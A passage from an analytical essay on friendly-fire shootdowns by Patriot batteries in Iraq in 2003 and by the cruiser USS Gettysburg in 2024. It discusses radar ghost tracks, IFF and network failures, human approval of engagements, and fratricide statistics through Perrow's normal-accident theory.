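On March 24, the day after the Tornado's loss, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. The battery's radar had apparently locked on to the jet, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003). The missile disabled the radar but hurt no one. The Defense Science Board counts this as the war's third fratricide incident involving Patriot and says that the pilot mistook the battery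 for an enemy one. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic. If so, nobody could have stopped the battery from firing at the F-16. But the claim rests on this one source, and a radar lock does not prove that the battery was about to fire.

According to Hawley, after the Tornado's loss commanders began holding launchers in standby with the system in automatic mode. This safeguard slowed the process, but it also changed what a person was approving. An operator who authorizes a semi-automatic engagement has selected a particular track, whereas someone who returns a launcher to ready may not have looked at the track at all and may think of the step as preparation.

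### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot missiles destroyed one of them and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes this sequence:

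1. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command center that directed the batteries.
2. The center designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also mistook the jet for a missile. It concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery and the troops it was protecting.
4. The matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

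The newspaper then says that the center ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary, which NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes directly, describes an order to get ready rather than an order to fire. According to the summary, the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", two missiles launched, and "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated in the process."

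This wording fits Hawley's account of the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command center meant the order as preparation, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot this under pressure.

Riggs (2004) had already reported in early 2004, in *Blue On Blue* for a Dallas television station, that an officer had told Echo Battery to bring its launchers up to operate, which in effect "cocked the gun". Riggs had been embedded with the battalion but left Echo Battery before the shootdown, so the account of this order comes from unnamed sources. Still, it appeared 10 months before Central Command's summary and agrees with it on this point.

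According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight, on the grounds that there was enough evidence by then that the shot was a mistake. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. White's father told reporters that his son had radioed that he saw two missiles launch. The father said they destroyed the jet in less than 10 seconds. If that is roughly right, the director had almost no time to recognize the mistake and act. Central Command decided that no discipline was warranted.

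### A false track or a real aircraft

The accounts agree about the order but not about what Patriot was tracking.

| | Central Command | Riggs | Hawley, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system tracked | The F/A-18 | The F/A-18 | A ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Source of the error | Not explained | Not established | Electromagnetic interference between radars |
| What the center ordered | "Launch status" | Launchers up to operate | "Bring your launchers to ready" |
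| Why the missiles hit the jet | It was the target | It was the target | A missile's seeker found it by chance |

Hawley attributes the shootdown to a PAC-3 missile's seeker, which he says was looking for a ballistic missile and found White's F/A-18 instead. But in 2007 he had written that Patriot misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board reported the same. Hawley does not say why his account changed.

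According to Riggs, the other F/A-18's symbol on another battery's display suddenly changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile, which is further evidence that Patriot was mislabeling real aircraft.

It is hard to see how accurate data on a fighter could resemble data on a ballistic missile. Patriot classifies a target partly by its speed, path and height, and Riggs says that the Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound. Something probably corrupted the data before the computer classified the track.

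Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested how this could happen in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. Two similar radars tracking the same aircraft in the same operating mode can produce "ghost" targets, he wrote, when one radar picks up an echo of the other's pulse and processes it as an echo of its own pulse.

A radar calculates distance by timing an echo and halving the length of the round trip. Suppose an aircraft is 60 kilometers from radar A and 40 kilometers from radar B, and B sends its pulse 200 microseconds after A does. Radio waves travel 60 kilometers in that time. B's pulse then travels 40 kilometers to the aircraft and 60 kilometers on to A. A processes this pulse as an echo of its own, so it calculates a round trip of 160 kilometers and places a target at 80 kilometers instead of 60.

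The ghost can also have the wrong speed. If the gap between the two radars' pulses grows by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost's apparent distance grows by 1.5 kilometers every second, which is about the speed of a ballistic missile, even if the aircraft is barely moving relative to the radar. These numbers are hypothetical, and it is not known whether the radars near Karbala behaved this way.

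If Postol is right, Central Command and Hawley could both be partly correct, because there was no missile but the false track came from a real aircraft. The ghost would also have been in the same direction as the jet from the radar that received the echo, which makes it less surprising that an interceptor ended up near the jet.

The question may be impossible to settle. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working that night. The Defense Science Board, which had access to classified briefings on the shootdowns, wrote that there was often not enough data to determine the exact causes.

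### Agreement between machines

Whatever the track was, the crews gave the reports from two batteries more weight than they deserved. The batteries had the same kind of radar and software, so both could easily misidentify the same aircraft or interference pattern. If each battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million times. If one repeats the other's mistake half the time, both will be wrong once in 2,000 times.

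The battalion already had reason to distrust its displays. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs repeatedly saw false missile tracks appear and heard the battalion commander demand an explanation from a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said afterward that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army report, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

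On the night of April 2, however, the symbol looked more credible than any false track the crews had seen. Several batteries were tracking it, and the system had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo Battery. An operator could have opened a page of more data that included the target's speed, but the missiles launched before anyone did. Opening the page might not have helped, because a ghost's speed would have been wrong there too.

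Riggs reports that the crew of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had orders to launch at the other F/A-18. But they were farther from the front and had more time, and their officers held fire while they examined the track data. If Alpha's launchers were also in standby, the safeguard worked there as commanders had intended.

The next day, Echo Battery's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command center and had the authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

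These two episodes are the best evidence from the war that operators can loosen the coupling, although both accounts come from one reporter's unnamed sources. Alpha's crew had time, and Echo's crew had learned to be suspicious. But a crew suspicious enough to ignore 15 false missiles might also ignore a real one.

### Three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense in the war a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It identified three shortfalls behind the fratricide incidents.

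Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly". Many training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing had also found that electronic identification had "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Poor IFF performance explains the Tornado's loss better than the F/A-18's, because nothing in the press reports of Central Command's summary suggests that White's IFF had failed.

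The members also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes shared and matched their tracks much less well than people assumed. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection even to its own battalion. The battery that shot down the Tornado was in this position. But the batteries involved in the F/A-18's loss were in contact with each other and with their command center, which made their crews more confident in a mistake. Better links will prevent fratricide only if they bring in information from a different kind of source, such as a flight plan or another type of radar.

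The third shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy, along with its protocols, displays and software. Its designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, which require a largely automatic system and operators who trust it. In Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while many friendly aircraft were in the air. The members recommended giving operators more control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

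This recommendation is reasonable, but more operator control would not have been enough to save the Tornado. The crew that shot it down probably already had control and about a minute to use it. Better displays and training would have helped them more. The F/A-18 shootdown supports the recommendation more strongly, because the tactical director did not intend to fire.

### Taking away the right to fire

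The Air Force had operational control of the Patriot units in Iraq. According to Hawley, after the F/A-18 was shot down, it withdrew their authority to engage, even in self-defense, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorized it. Riggs reported that Echo Battery still had authority to fire the next day, so the change may have taken time to reach every unit, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

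Under the new rule, a controller outside the Patriot force had to make a decision before a false track could lead to a launch. This loosened the coupling more than putting launchers on standby had, because the controller had to approve the specific engagement and had a wider view of the air traffic.

Hawley thinks the change effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. In the earlier example of a missile with a range of 150 kilometers, the operators had about 100 seconds. That might be enough time to call an Air Force controller if the line was open and the controller was ready, but not if several missiles arrived together. A battery without working communications, like the one that shot down the Tornado, could not have defended anyone.

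Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the arrangement was never tested. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held engagement authority for all Patriot shots. This is Perrow's conflict between central control and local discretion, and the military chose central control after local crews had shot down friendly aircraft.

### What kind of accidents these were

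Hawley and Scharre both call the two shootdowns normal accidents. The label fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado.

The Tornado shootdown was mostly a component failure accident. The jet's transponder failed, Patriot's classification criteria were too broad, and the Patriot crew fired early, as the Army had taught them. This combination of failures was foreseeable. Exercises had exposed the weakness of Mode 4, and Hawley says that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended two ordinary remedies, an IFF check with every aircraft after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. In 2006 a British coroner called the death of the Tornado's navigator "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006).

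The case has some marks of complexity. The transponder's invisible failure affected two checks at once, as did the missing communications equipment. The official investigations also found no serious misconduct, which fits Perrow's description of a true system accident. But investigators could explain the sequence of events without finding any interaction that would have surprised an engineer familiar with the system.

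The F/A-18's loss involved stranger interactions. A false or corrupted track appeared at several places, and each report made the others more convincing. In response to the Tornado shootdown, commanders had put launchers on standby as a safeguard, which gave a routine order a second meaning that the person giving it did not intend. The standby launchers are a clear example of Perrow's warning that safety devices can create new kinds of accident.

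Even so, the F/A-18 shootdown does not fully meet Perrow's strict definition. The Army knew about the false tracks before the invasion and did not warn everyone who needed to know, and Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for reaching launch status. Someone who considers these serious mistakes would call the shootdown a component failure accident with an unusual ending. But following the procedures or sharing the warnings would still have left later officers at risk of firing a launcher when they only meant to ready it. To remove that risk, the Army would have had to make sure that readying a launcher could never fire it.

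## Networked air defenses and the USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

Late on December 21, 2024 (GMT), the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea and destroyed one of them, even though the cruiser was connected to other radars, to command posts and to the friendly aircraft themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had little information except from its own radar, and connections like the cruiser's are an obvious remedy for that problem.

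Fortune (2024) reported within hours that it was unclear how the crew could have made this mistake when ships in a battle group are linked by radar and radio. *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, from TWZ (formerly The War Zone), found the shootdown "all the more puzzling" because Gettysburg had far better networking than Vincennes had in 1988. Both articles assume that a network protects friendly aircraft, which depends on what the connected units share and how they combine it.

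### What the networks share

Link 16 is a radio network that connects ships, aircraft and ground units. Participants take turns transmitting in time slots of 1/128 of a second. Some of their messages are track reports, which give the position, course and identity of an object that the sender has detected. Others, which the Navy calls "precise participant location and identification" (PPLI) messages, give the sender's own position and identity. A jet that sends PPLI messages identifies itself without waiting for an IFF query, so a ship on the same network can recognize it even if IFF has failed.

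Ships share processed tracks over Link 16, and those with the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) also exchange the measurements used to produce them. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a processor aboard each CEC ship or radar plane combines that unit's radar and IFF measurements with those from other CEC units within line of sight, and builds a single composite track of each object. The ship's combat system can use that track to engage a target.

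The Army's equivalent is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). *IBCS at the Crossroads* (Laird, 2026) explains that the Army's older air defenses each had their own radar picture, fire-control logic and command post, which left gaps when threats came from several directions. IBCS breaks up these self-contained units by connecting Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and smaller Sentinel radars to a common network through interface kits. Soldiers direct them from "engagement operations centers", and radio relays extend the network over hills and long distances.

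### From a distant radar to a launcher

Suppose that a cruise missile flies low up a valley toward an airfield. A ridge hides it from the radar at the airfield, but a Sentinel radar 40 kilometers away can see it. With IBCS, the engagement might go like this:

1. The Sentinel detects the missile and sends its data into the network.
2. A relay on the ridge passes the data to an operations center near the airfield.
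3. Software at the center compares the data with the tracks it already has. It either updates one of them or starts a new one.
4. The software classifies and identifies the object, using its movement, any IFF reply and reports from other units.
5. It works out which launcher can reach the object, and an operator approves the shot.
6. The launcher fires, and a radar that can see the target supports the interceptor until the interceptor's own seeker takes over.

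The Army flight-tested something close to this in August 2025. IBCS and a new radar called LTAMDS tracked and classified a simulated aircraft or cruise missile, IBCS calculated the engagement, and a Patriot interceptor defeated the target, according to ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025).

At sea, a radar plane can give a ship's crew much more time to decide. In the earlier Aegis example, the crew had 56 seconds to decide about a missile that came over the horizon at 25 kilometers. By the same horizon formula, a radar plane at 6,400 meters could detect a missile 4 meters above the sea at 4.12 × (80 + 2), or about 338 kilometers. Even if the plane did not report the missile until the missile was 150 kilometers from the ship, the crew would have almost eight minutes before the last useful moment to fire.

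A network can also supply substitutes, the other kind of slack in Perrow's theory. If a radio breaks, a network may offer other communication links, which an isolated battery lacks. When communications were degraded during a test in October 2025, IBCS sent its data through the surviving links, according to the trade publication Army Recognition.

### Duplicates, swaps and wrong labels

Many of the errors begin in step 3, where the software has to decide whether two reports describe the same object. If two radars disagree about the direction of north by half a degree, an aircraft 100 kilometers away will appear in two places about 870 meters apart. If one report is also four seconds old, a jet flying at 250 meters per second will have moved a kilometer since that report.

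The software therefore has to treat reports within some distance of each other as one aircraft. If that distance is too small, one jet becomes two tracks. The IFF reply may attach to only one, and the other then looks like an unidentified aircraft flying beside a friendly one. If the distance is too large, two aircraft become one track, and the software may label an enemy as friendly. No setting prevents both errors, especially in crowded airspace.

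Tracks can swap identities when two aircraft fly close together and then separate, as a tanker and the jet it refuels must do. The software has to estimate which track belongs to which aircraft, and an error can give one aircraft the other's identity. People can make the same mistake with track numbers, as someone aboard Vincennes did after the network reused one.

A label can also be wrong before it enters the network. TWZ's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense* describes an alert in which one of the radars around the US capital produced a "mirror track", a false copy of a harmless airplane's transponder signal where there was no airplane. Human error made the confusion worse. But the system flagged the track at once and automatically pointed cameras at the spot, because no radar echo matched the transponder signal. The cameras could help because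 they did not depend on transponders, whereas more displays of the same transponder data would have shown the same false track.

### What the tests have covered

Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS, says the system succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests between 2015 and 2025. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) reports that soldiers used it against two maneuvering cruise missiles in a "contested environment" on October 2, 2025. These results are good evidence that the network can get a usable track from a radar to an interceptor. They are much weaker evidence that it can avoid fratricide, because almost everything that flies toward the defenders on a closed test range is a target, and few friendly aircraft return with broken transponders.

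DOT&E's evaluation might include more about that, but its reports on IBCS are classified. A new round of operational testing began in June 2025, and DOT&E expected it to end in early 2026. Some of the equipment that will join the network is less mature. A platoon of the Army's newer short-range launchers, called IFPC, will depend on an IBCS operations center, a Sentinel radar and at least one relay, and DOT&E wants more testing before it can fully judge how well they work together. The Army also planned further tests of LTAMDS in fiscal year 2026, according to DOT&E.

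CEC has been in full service since 2005, and a Navy article promises that with it the service has "no peers, no fear" (Kunstmann (2025), in *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, is the source of the phrase). Twenty years on, DOT&E still had too little data to judge the effectiveness of CEC with the current generation of Aegis software. The Navy had trouble assembling a working network to test:

- An earlier test was inadequate, DOT&E found, partly because the E-2D, the Navy's carrier-based radar plane, was unreliable.
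- In December 2023 the Navy tested CEC on a Zumwalt-class destroyer. Equipment on a supporting unit failed, so testers could not evaluate how CEC distributes data, which was one of the main purposes of the test. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* gives this account.
- In March 2025 the cruiser USS Chosin, a sister ship of Gettysburg, practiced tracking with the destroyer USS Mustin. The exercises "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC", in DOT&E's words, and mechanical and electrical problems aboard Chosin cut the test short.

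The Navy now expects to finish testing this version of CEC in fiscal year 2028. DOT&E also reports continuing concerns about the reliability of the SPY-1 radar and the displays that Aegis crews use.

The public summaries do not detail Chosin's problems, so outsiders cannot tell whether they involved wrong identities. But the cancelled and shortened tests show that the Navy struggled to get several complicated units working at the same time, as a network requires, even on dates it had chosen.

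### Five ships and one label

Supporters of networking argue that shared data lets each crew check its identification of a target against other sources, which the isolated Patriot battery could not do. But a network can also spread one wrong label to every shooter and make several reports from a single source look like independent confirmation. Each claim is true of some networks, and a simple calculation shows how those networks differ.

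Suppose five ships watch the same friendly jets. Each ship fails to label one jet in 50 as friendly because of a fault in that ship's equipment. Another one in 200 has no friendly label aboard any ship because the jet's transponder is broken. A crew working alone would therefore see about one friendly jet in 40 without a friendly label.

If the ships pool their data and accept a friendly label from any one of them, about one jet in 200 goes without a label. That is a fifth of the rate for one ship alone, but far higher than the one in about 300 million that someone might expect if the five ships' identifications were independent. All five ships will almost never have separate faults at once, but a broken transponder still affects them all.

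The result reverses if the ships follow a different rule. Suppose that one ship's failure to recognize a jet is enough to mark it as a possible threat on all five displays. About one friendly jet in ten would then get the wrong label, which is four times worse than having no network. The equipment is identical in both cases. (The lenient rule has its own cost, since an enemy aircraft that one ship mistakes for a friend would be safe from all five.)

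These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the number of ships matters less than how they settle disagreements and how many faults they share. Shared faults are easy to overlook because, on Link 16, the unit with the best data on an object normally reports it and everyone else displays that report. Five crews who see "unknown" beside a symbol may all be reading one crew's judgment. The Patriot crews near Karbala in 2003 gained confidence from roughly this kind of agreement.

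### The return to the carrier

Gettysburg coordinated air defense for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group. The Navy released its investigation of the shootdown on December 4, 2025 (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). According to Air Force Times, the public version is 152 pages long and many of its conclusions are blacked out.

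The cruiser and the carrier had spent little time operating together. The Navy cut a planned 10-day training voyage for the whole group to two days because it had too few refueling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The cruiser had entered the Red Sea on December 18, three days before the carrier's first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen.

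Nobody aboard Gettysburg took part in planning those strikes. Members of the watch team in its combat information center did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return, or how the Houthis might respond.

The carrier launched the strikes at about 5 p.m. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors about it. According to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the strike group shot down two anti-ship missiles and two drones, and more drones were reported in the air. Fabey, in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*, notes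 that the group had been defending itself for several hours.

As the jets came back, some messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser's display labeled two approaching F/A-18Fs "unknown", and the crew took them for Houthi anti-ship missiles.

Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., Gettysburg's crew fired two SM-2 missiles. The crew of a jet serving as a tanker saw the first missile climb and thought it was chasing a drone. Then it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit their jet. The second missile followed a jet that had taken fuel from the tanker shortly before. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. Gettysburg's crew had also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire at it.

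### What could have identified the jets

The watch might have recognized the aircraft as friendly from any one of several sources. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation at length on the condition of those sources.

| Source of identification | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults, unknown to the people on watch |
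| Link 16 | Repeated outages in the preceding hours and days, and a problem with PPLI messages |
| Gettysburg's SPY-1 radar | Coverage reduced for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D radar plane | Trouble with its radar |
| Plan for the jets' return | Poorly understood aboard the cruiser |
| Other crews and the carrier's staff | Some had information that the jets were friendly |

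The IFF faults took several forms. Sometimes the displayed replies were out of date, and sometimes the display showed no replies to Mode 5, the encrypted query. At other times the replies did not correlate with CEC, which presumably means that the software received them but did not attach them to the right composite track. This last fault is an example of the matching problem in step 3. The symbol on the screen can remain "unknown" even when the jet's transponder works and the ship's antenna receives its reply.

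The watch had just changed when the jets returned, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). A missing reply therefore looked much more suspicious to them than it should have. The ship's faults had also not been properly reported up the chain of command, so people elsewhere in the strike group had less reason to question what Gettysburg reported.

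An unrelated helicopter landing affected how the cruiser's crew saw the fighters. The crew reduced the SPY-1's coverage while their MH-60R landed, presumably to keep the powerful beam away from the helicopter. When full coverage returned, an aircraft in the blocked area would have had little or no track history. The crew would have seen a nearby object heading toward the ships, without having watched it fly back from a strike. The E-2D could have filled that gap if its radar had been working properly.

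The strike group had tolerated faults in IFF and Link 16 for weeks, which made it much more likely that all four sources would fail together. If four independent sources were each out of action a tenth of the time, all four would be out at once one ten-thousandth of the time. If the IFF and Link 16 faults are taken as given, only the other two have to coincide, which would happen one hundredth of the time. Because the strike group operated around the clock, all four were likely to fail together at some point.

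The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. That claim is hard to reconcile with the investigators' descriptions of the faults and with the article's own mention of broken IFF and radar. It may mean only that the missiles and launchers worked properly.

The Station HYPO blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that CEC was down that night, that the ship had not reported it, and that a working CEC would have identified the jet independently of every other system. The press accounts of the investigation do not confirm that CEC was down, though Business Insider reports "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main interoperability system early in the deployment, with problems in identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. CEC could not have identified the jet independently, because it gets its identities partly from the IFF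 measurements of the ships and aircraft connected to it. It could have helped only if another unit had a good reply from the jet and the software matched that reply to the right track.

### The decision to shoot

The press accounts of the investigation do not name the mode Aegis was in. They quote the investigators on the captain's "decision to engage", and they agree that the crew targeted a third aircraft without firing at it. Both details suggest that a person had to approve each shot. The fully automatic setting, Auto-Special, seems unlikely. It remains possible because activating it is also a decision, and the crew can still stop it from engaging a particular track.

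If approval was required, the approval step failed twice in about a minute. Investigators concluded that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. Hodges left the command in January 2025. Navy officials have declined to say what other action they took against those involved.

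The investigators also blamed people outside the cruiser. Watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They failed to provide what the Navy calls forceful backup, which means speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The investigators found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

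Networks are supposed to provide a second opinion, and one was available that night. At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what had been a hostile missile track. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet". But the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes, and Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop.

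The time available to intervene was shorter than those five minutes, because both missiles had left the ship by 11:26. Someone who recognized the mistake at the first launch had at most about a minute to prevent the second, and a little longer to make it miss by withholding the ship's guidance beam. The Patriot crew had a similar amount of time, one minute, before they shot down the Tornado. In Gettysburg's case, though, the person who recognized the mistake might have been aboard another ship and would have had to reach the cruiser over a busy voice circuit.

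The investigators were probably thinking of the period before the first launch, when the strike group had more time. Anyone who knew that Gettysburg's IFF was faulty, or that jets were still in the air, could have told the new watch before a symbol appeared. Limited joint training made such a warning less likely. A member of the group told investigators that during the two-day voyage they never had a chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

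In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen mistakenly targeted a US MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. The same malfunction could have left the frigate without a defense against a real missile.

In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three US F-15Es within days of the start of the US campaign against Iran, again raising suspicions about identification. JED (2026), a journal on electronic warfare, quotes a commentator who thought that IFF was "perhaps not working correctly", though this was little more than an educated guess so soon after the event.

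### Repairs across the fleet

After the shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF interoperability problem aboard Gettysburg was not confined to cruisers. An officer told reporters that the problem was "across the board" and that the Navy and its contractors had worked to fix the software. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. It also started 15 initiatives to improve combat training.

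The fleet-wide fault is the best evidence from this case for skeptics of networking. In the five-ship example, the network helped because the ships' faults were independent. If all five ships run software with the same defect, and it affects the same jet on each of them, the network does not protect against it. The public accounts do not show that this happened on December 21, but the fault made it possible.

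Common software also has an advantage, because the engineers had to find the defect only once and a repair can reach every ship. A fault caused by one crew's habits or one badly connected wire, like the one aboard Stark, can stay hidden on a single ship for years.

Software repairs cannot address every cause, however. Helicopters will still need to land, watches will still change, and radar planes will still break down. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to "effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Each fault had seemed tolerable to the people dealing with it, and nobody had assessed their combined risk.

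### More slack and more complexity

Arguably, the network had little to do with the shootdown because much of it was not working. On this view, Gettysburg was in much the same position as the isolated Patriot battery, and better connections would have saved the jet. There is a lot of truth in this, since one timely PPLI message, correctly displayed, might have prevented the shootdown.

But the Patriot battery's crew at least knew that their communications equipment had not arrived. Investigators blamed the Gettysburg shootdown on an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. A crew that knows it is isolated can ask more questions by radio or demand stronger evidence before it fires. If it wrongly believes it is connected, it has no reason to take these precautions, and it will treat the lack of a friendly label as if several working systems had failed to identify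 the aircraft as friendly.

The network therefore added both slack and complexity. The slack came from other radars, a second way to identify aircraft, and people aboard other ships who could object. In a strike group that had trained together, with working equipment, these would probably have prevented the shots. The added complexity showed in how the failures interacted. A helicopter landing hid the approach of jets that a radar plane could not see properly, while a new watch did not question missing replies from a faulty IFF system. This places a networked Aegis ship further toward the complex side of Perrow's chart than the same ship working alone.

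The shootdown still falls outside Perrow's strict definition of a system accident. The equipment faults had persisted for weeks, the Navy had knowingly shortened the training, and its investigators judged the captain's decision imprudent. But it is closer in form to Three Mile Island than the Tornado shootdown was, because several tolerable problems combined in a way the people on watch did not understand.

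Whether the approval step and the network loosened the coupling depended on how people used them. Waiting would have done no harm because the jets were friendly, but the crew could not know that. A second opinion was available within the strike group but did not reach the crew in time. The interactions among the faults, by contrast, affected what the crew saw without anyone doing anything.

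## What combat records say about how often these systems err

Combat statistics can show how many engagements went well, which an accident investigation cannot do because it starts from one that went wrong. The statistics must include counts of correct engagements, mistaken engagements and friendly aircraft that nobody fired at. For Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, at least rough figures for all three are public, which is rare.

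### Two in eleven

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion destroyed friendly jets, a fratricide rate of 18 percent (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

The nine successes against Iraqi missiles are fairly well established. The Defense Science Board used data from other sensors to confirm eight of them and judged the ninth probable. The record from the 1991 Gulf War is much weaker. Early reports had Patriot working almost perfectly, but congressional auditors found in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about 9 percent of the reported intercepts, according to Boese in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

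Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 2 mistakes in 11 runs from about 2 to 52 percent, so the record is consistent with a weapon that hits friendly aircraft once in 50 shots or once in two. Even this range assumes that the 11 engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, but commanders changed how they used the launchers after the first shootdown.

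The percentage also depends on what counts as an engagement. Including the automatic shot at a spurious track shortly before the Tornado's loss gives 3 mistakes in 12, or 25 percent. Patriot crews also let six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land, according to Boese. A count of how often an apparent missile was really a friendly jet should include those six, which gives 2 in 17, or 12 percent. It should also include the 15 false missiles that Echo Battery's crew ignored on April 3. If all 15 were friendly aircraft, 17 of 32 apparent missiles were friendly, or 53 percent.

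### What to divide by

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) in the 30 days of the war, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the area. If every flight had passed every battery once, the batteries would have had about 2.46 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. No aircraft passed every battery, but a battery could observe the same aircraft repeatedly. The Defense Science Board wrote only that the possible observations were "in the millions".

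| Two shootdowns divided by | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18 percent | When Patriot fired, how likely was the target to be friendly? |
| 41,000 sorties | 1 in 20,500 | How likely was a flight to end in a Patriot shootdown? |
| About 2.5 million possible observations | 1 in 1.2 million | How often did a chance to mistake a friend lead to a loss? |
| 1,800 battery-days | 1 in 900 | How long could a battery operate before it shot down a friend? |

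An operator looking at a hostile symbol needs the error rate per engagement, because the system has already picked this object out of thousands. That rate depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas and the crews had made the same two mistakes, 2 of 92 engagements, or about 2 percent, would have been errors, although Patriot would have been no better at telling jets from missiles.

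Aircrews care more about the rate per sortie, which is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The rate per observation looks the most reassuring but is the easiest to misread, because observations of the same jet are not independent. A jet whose transponder has failed will not reply to any battery it passes.

Perrow's claim that accidents happen "sooner or later" is about time, so the rate per battery-day is the most relevant measure. With 60 batteries in the field, even one shootdown per 900 battery-days means one every 15 days on average.

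### A small error rate among many friends

The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a system can identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong about a large share of the objects it classifies as hostile.

If Patriot wrongly labeled one friendly sortie in 10,000 as hostile and recognized nearly all nine missiles, it would mislabel about 4.1 of the 41,000 sorties. Of the roughly 13.1 objects it labeled hostile, 31 percent would then be friendly, even though it had classified 99.99 percent of friendly sorties correctly.

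The error rate is invented. It is about twice the rate of actual shootdowns, which is plausible because some wrong labels never lead to a shot. The share of hostile labels that are wrong would be 4 percent at one error in 100,000 sorties and 82 percent at one in 1,000.

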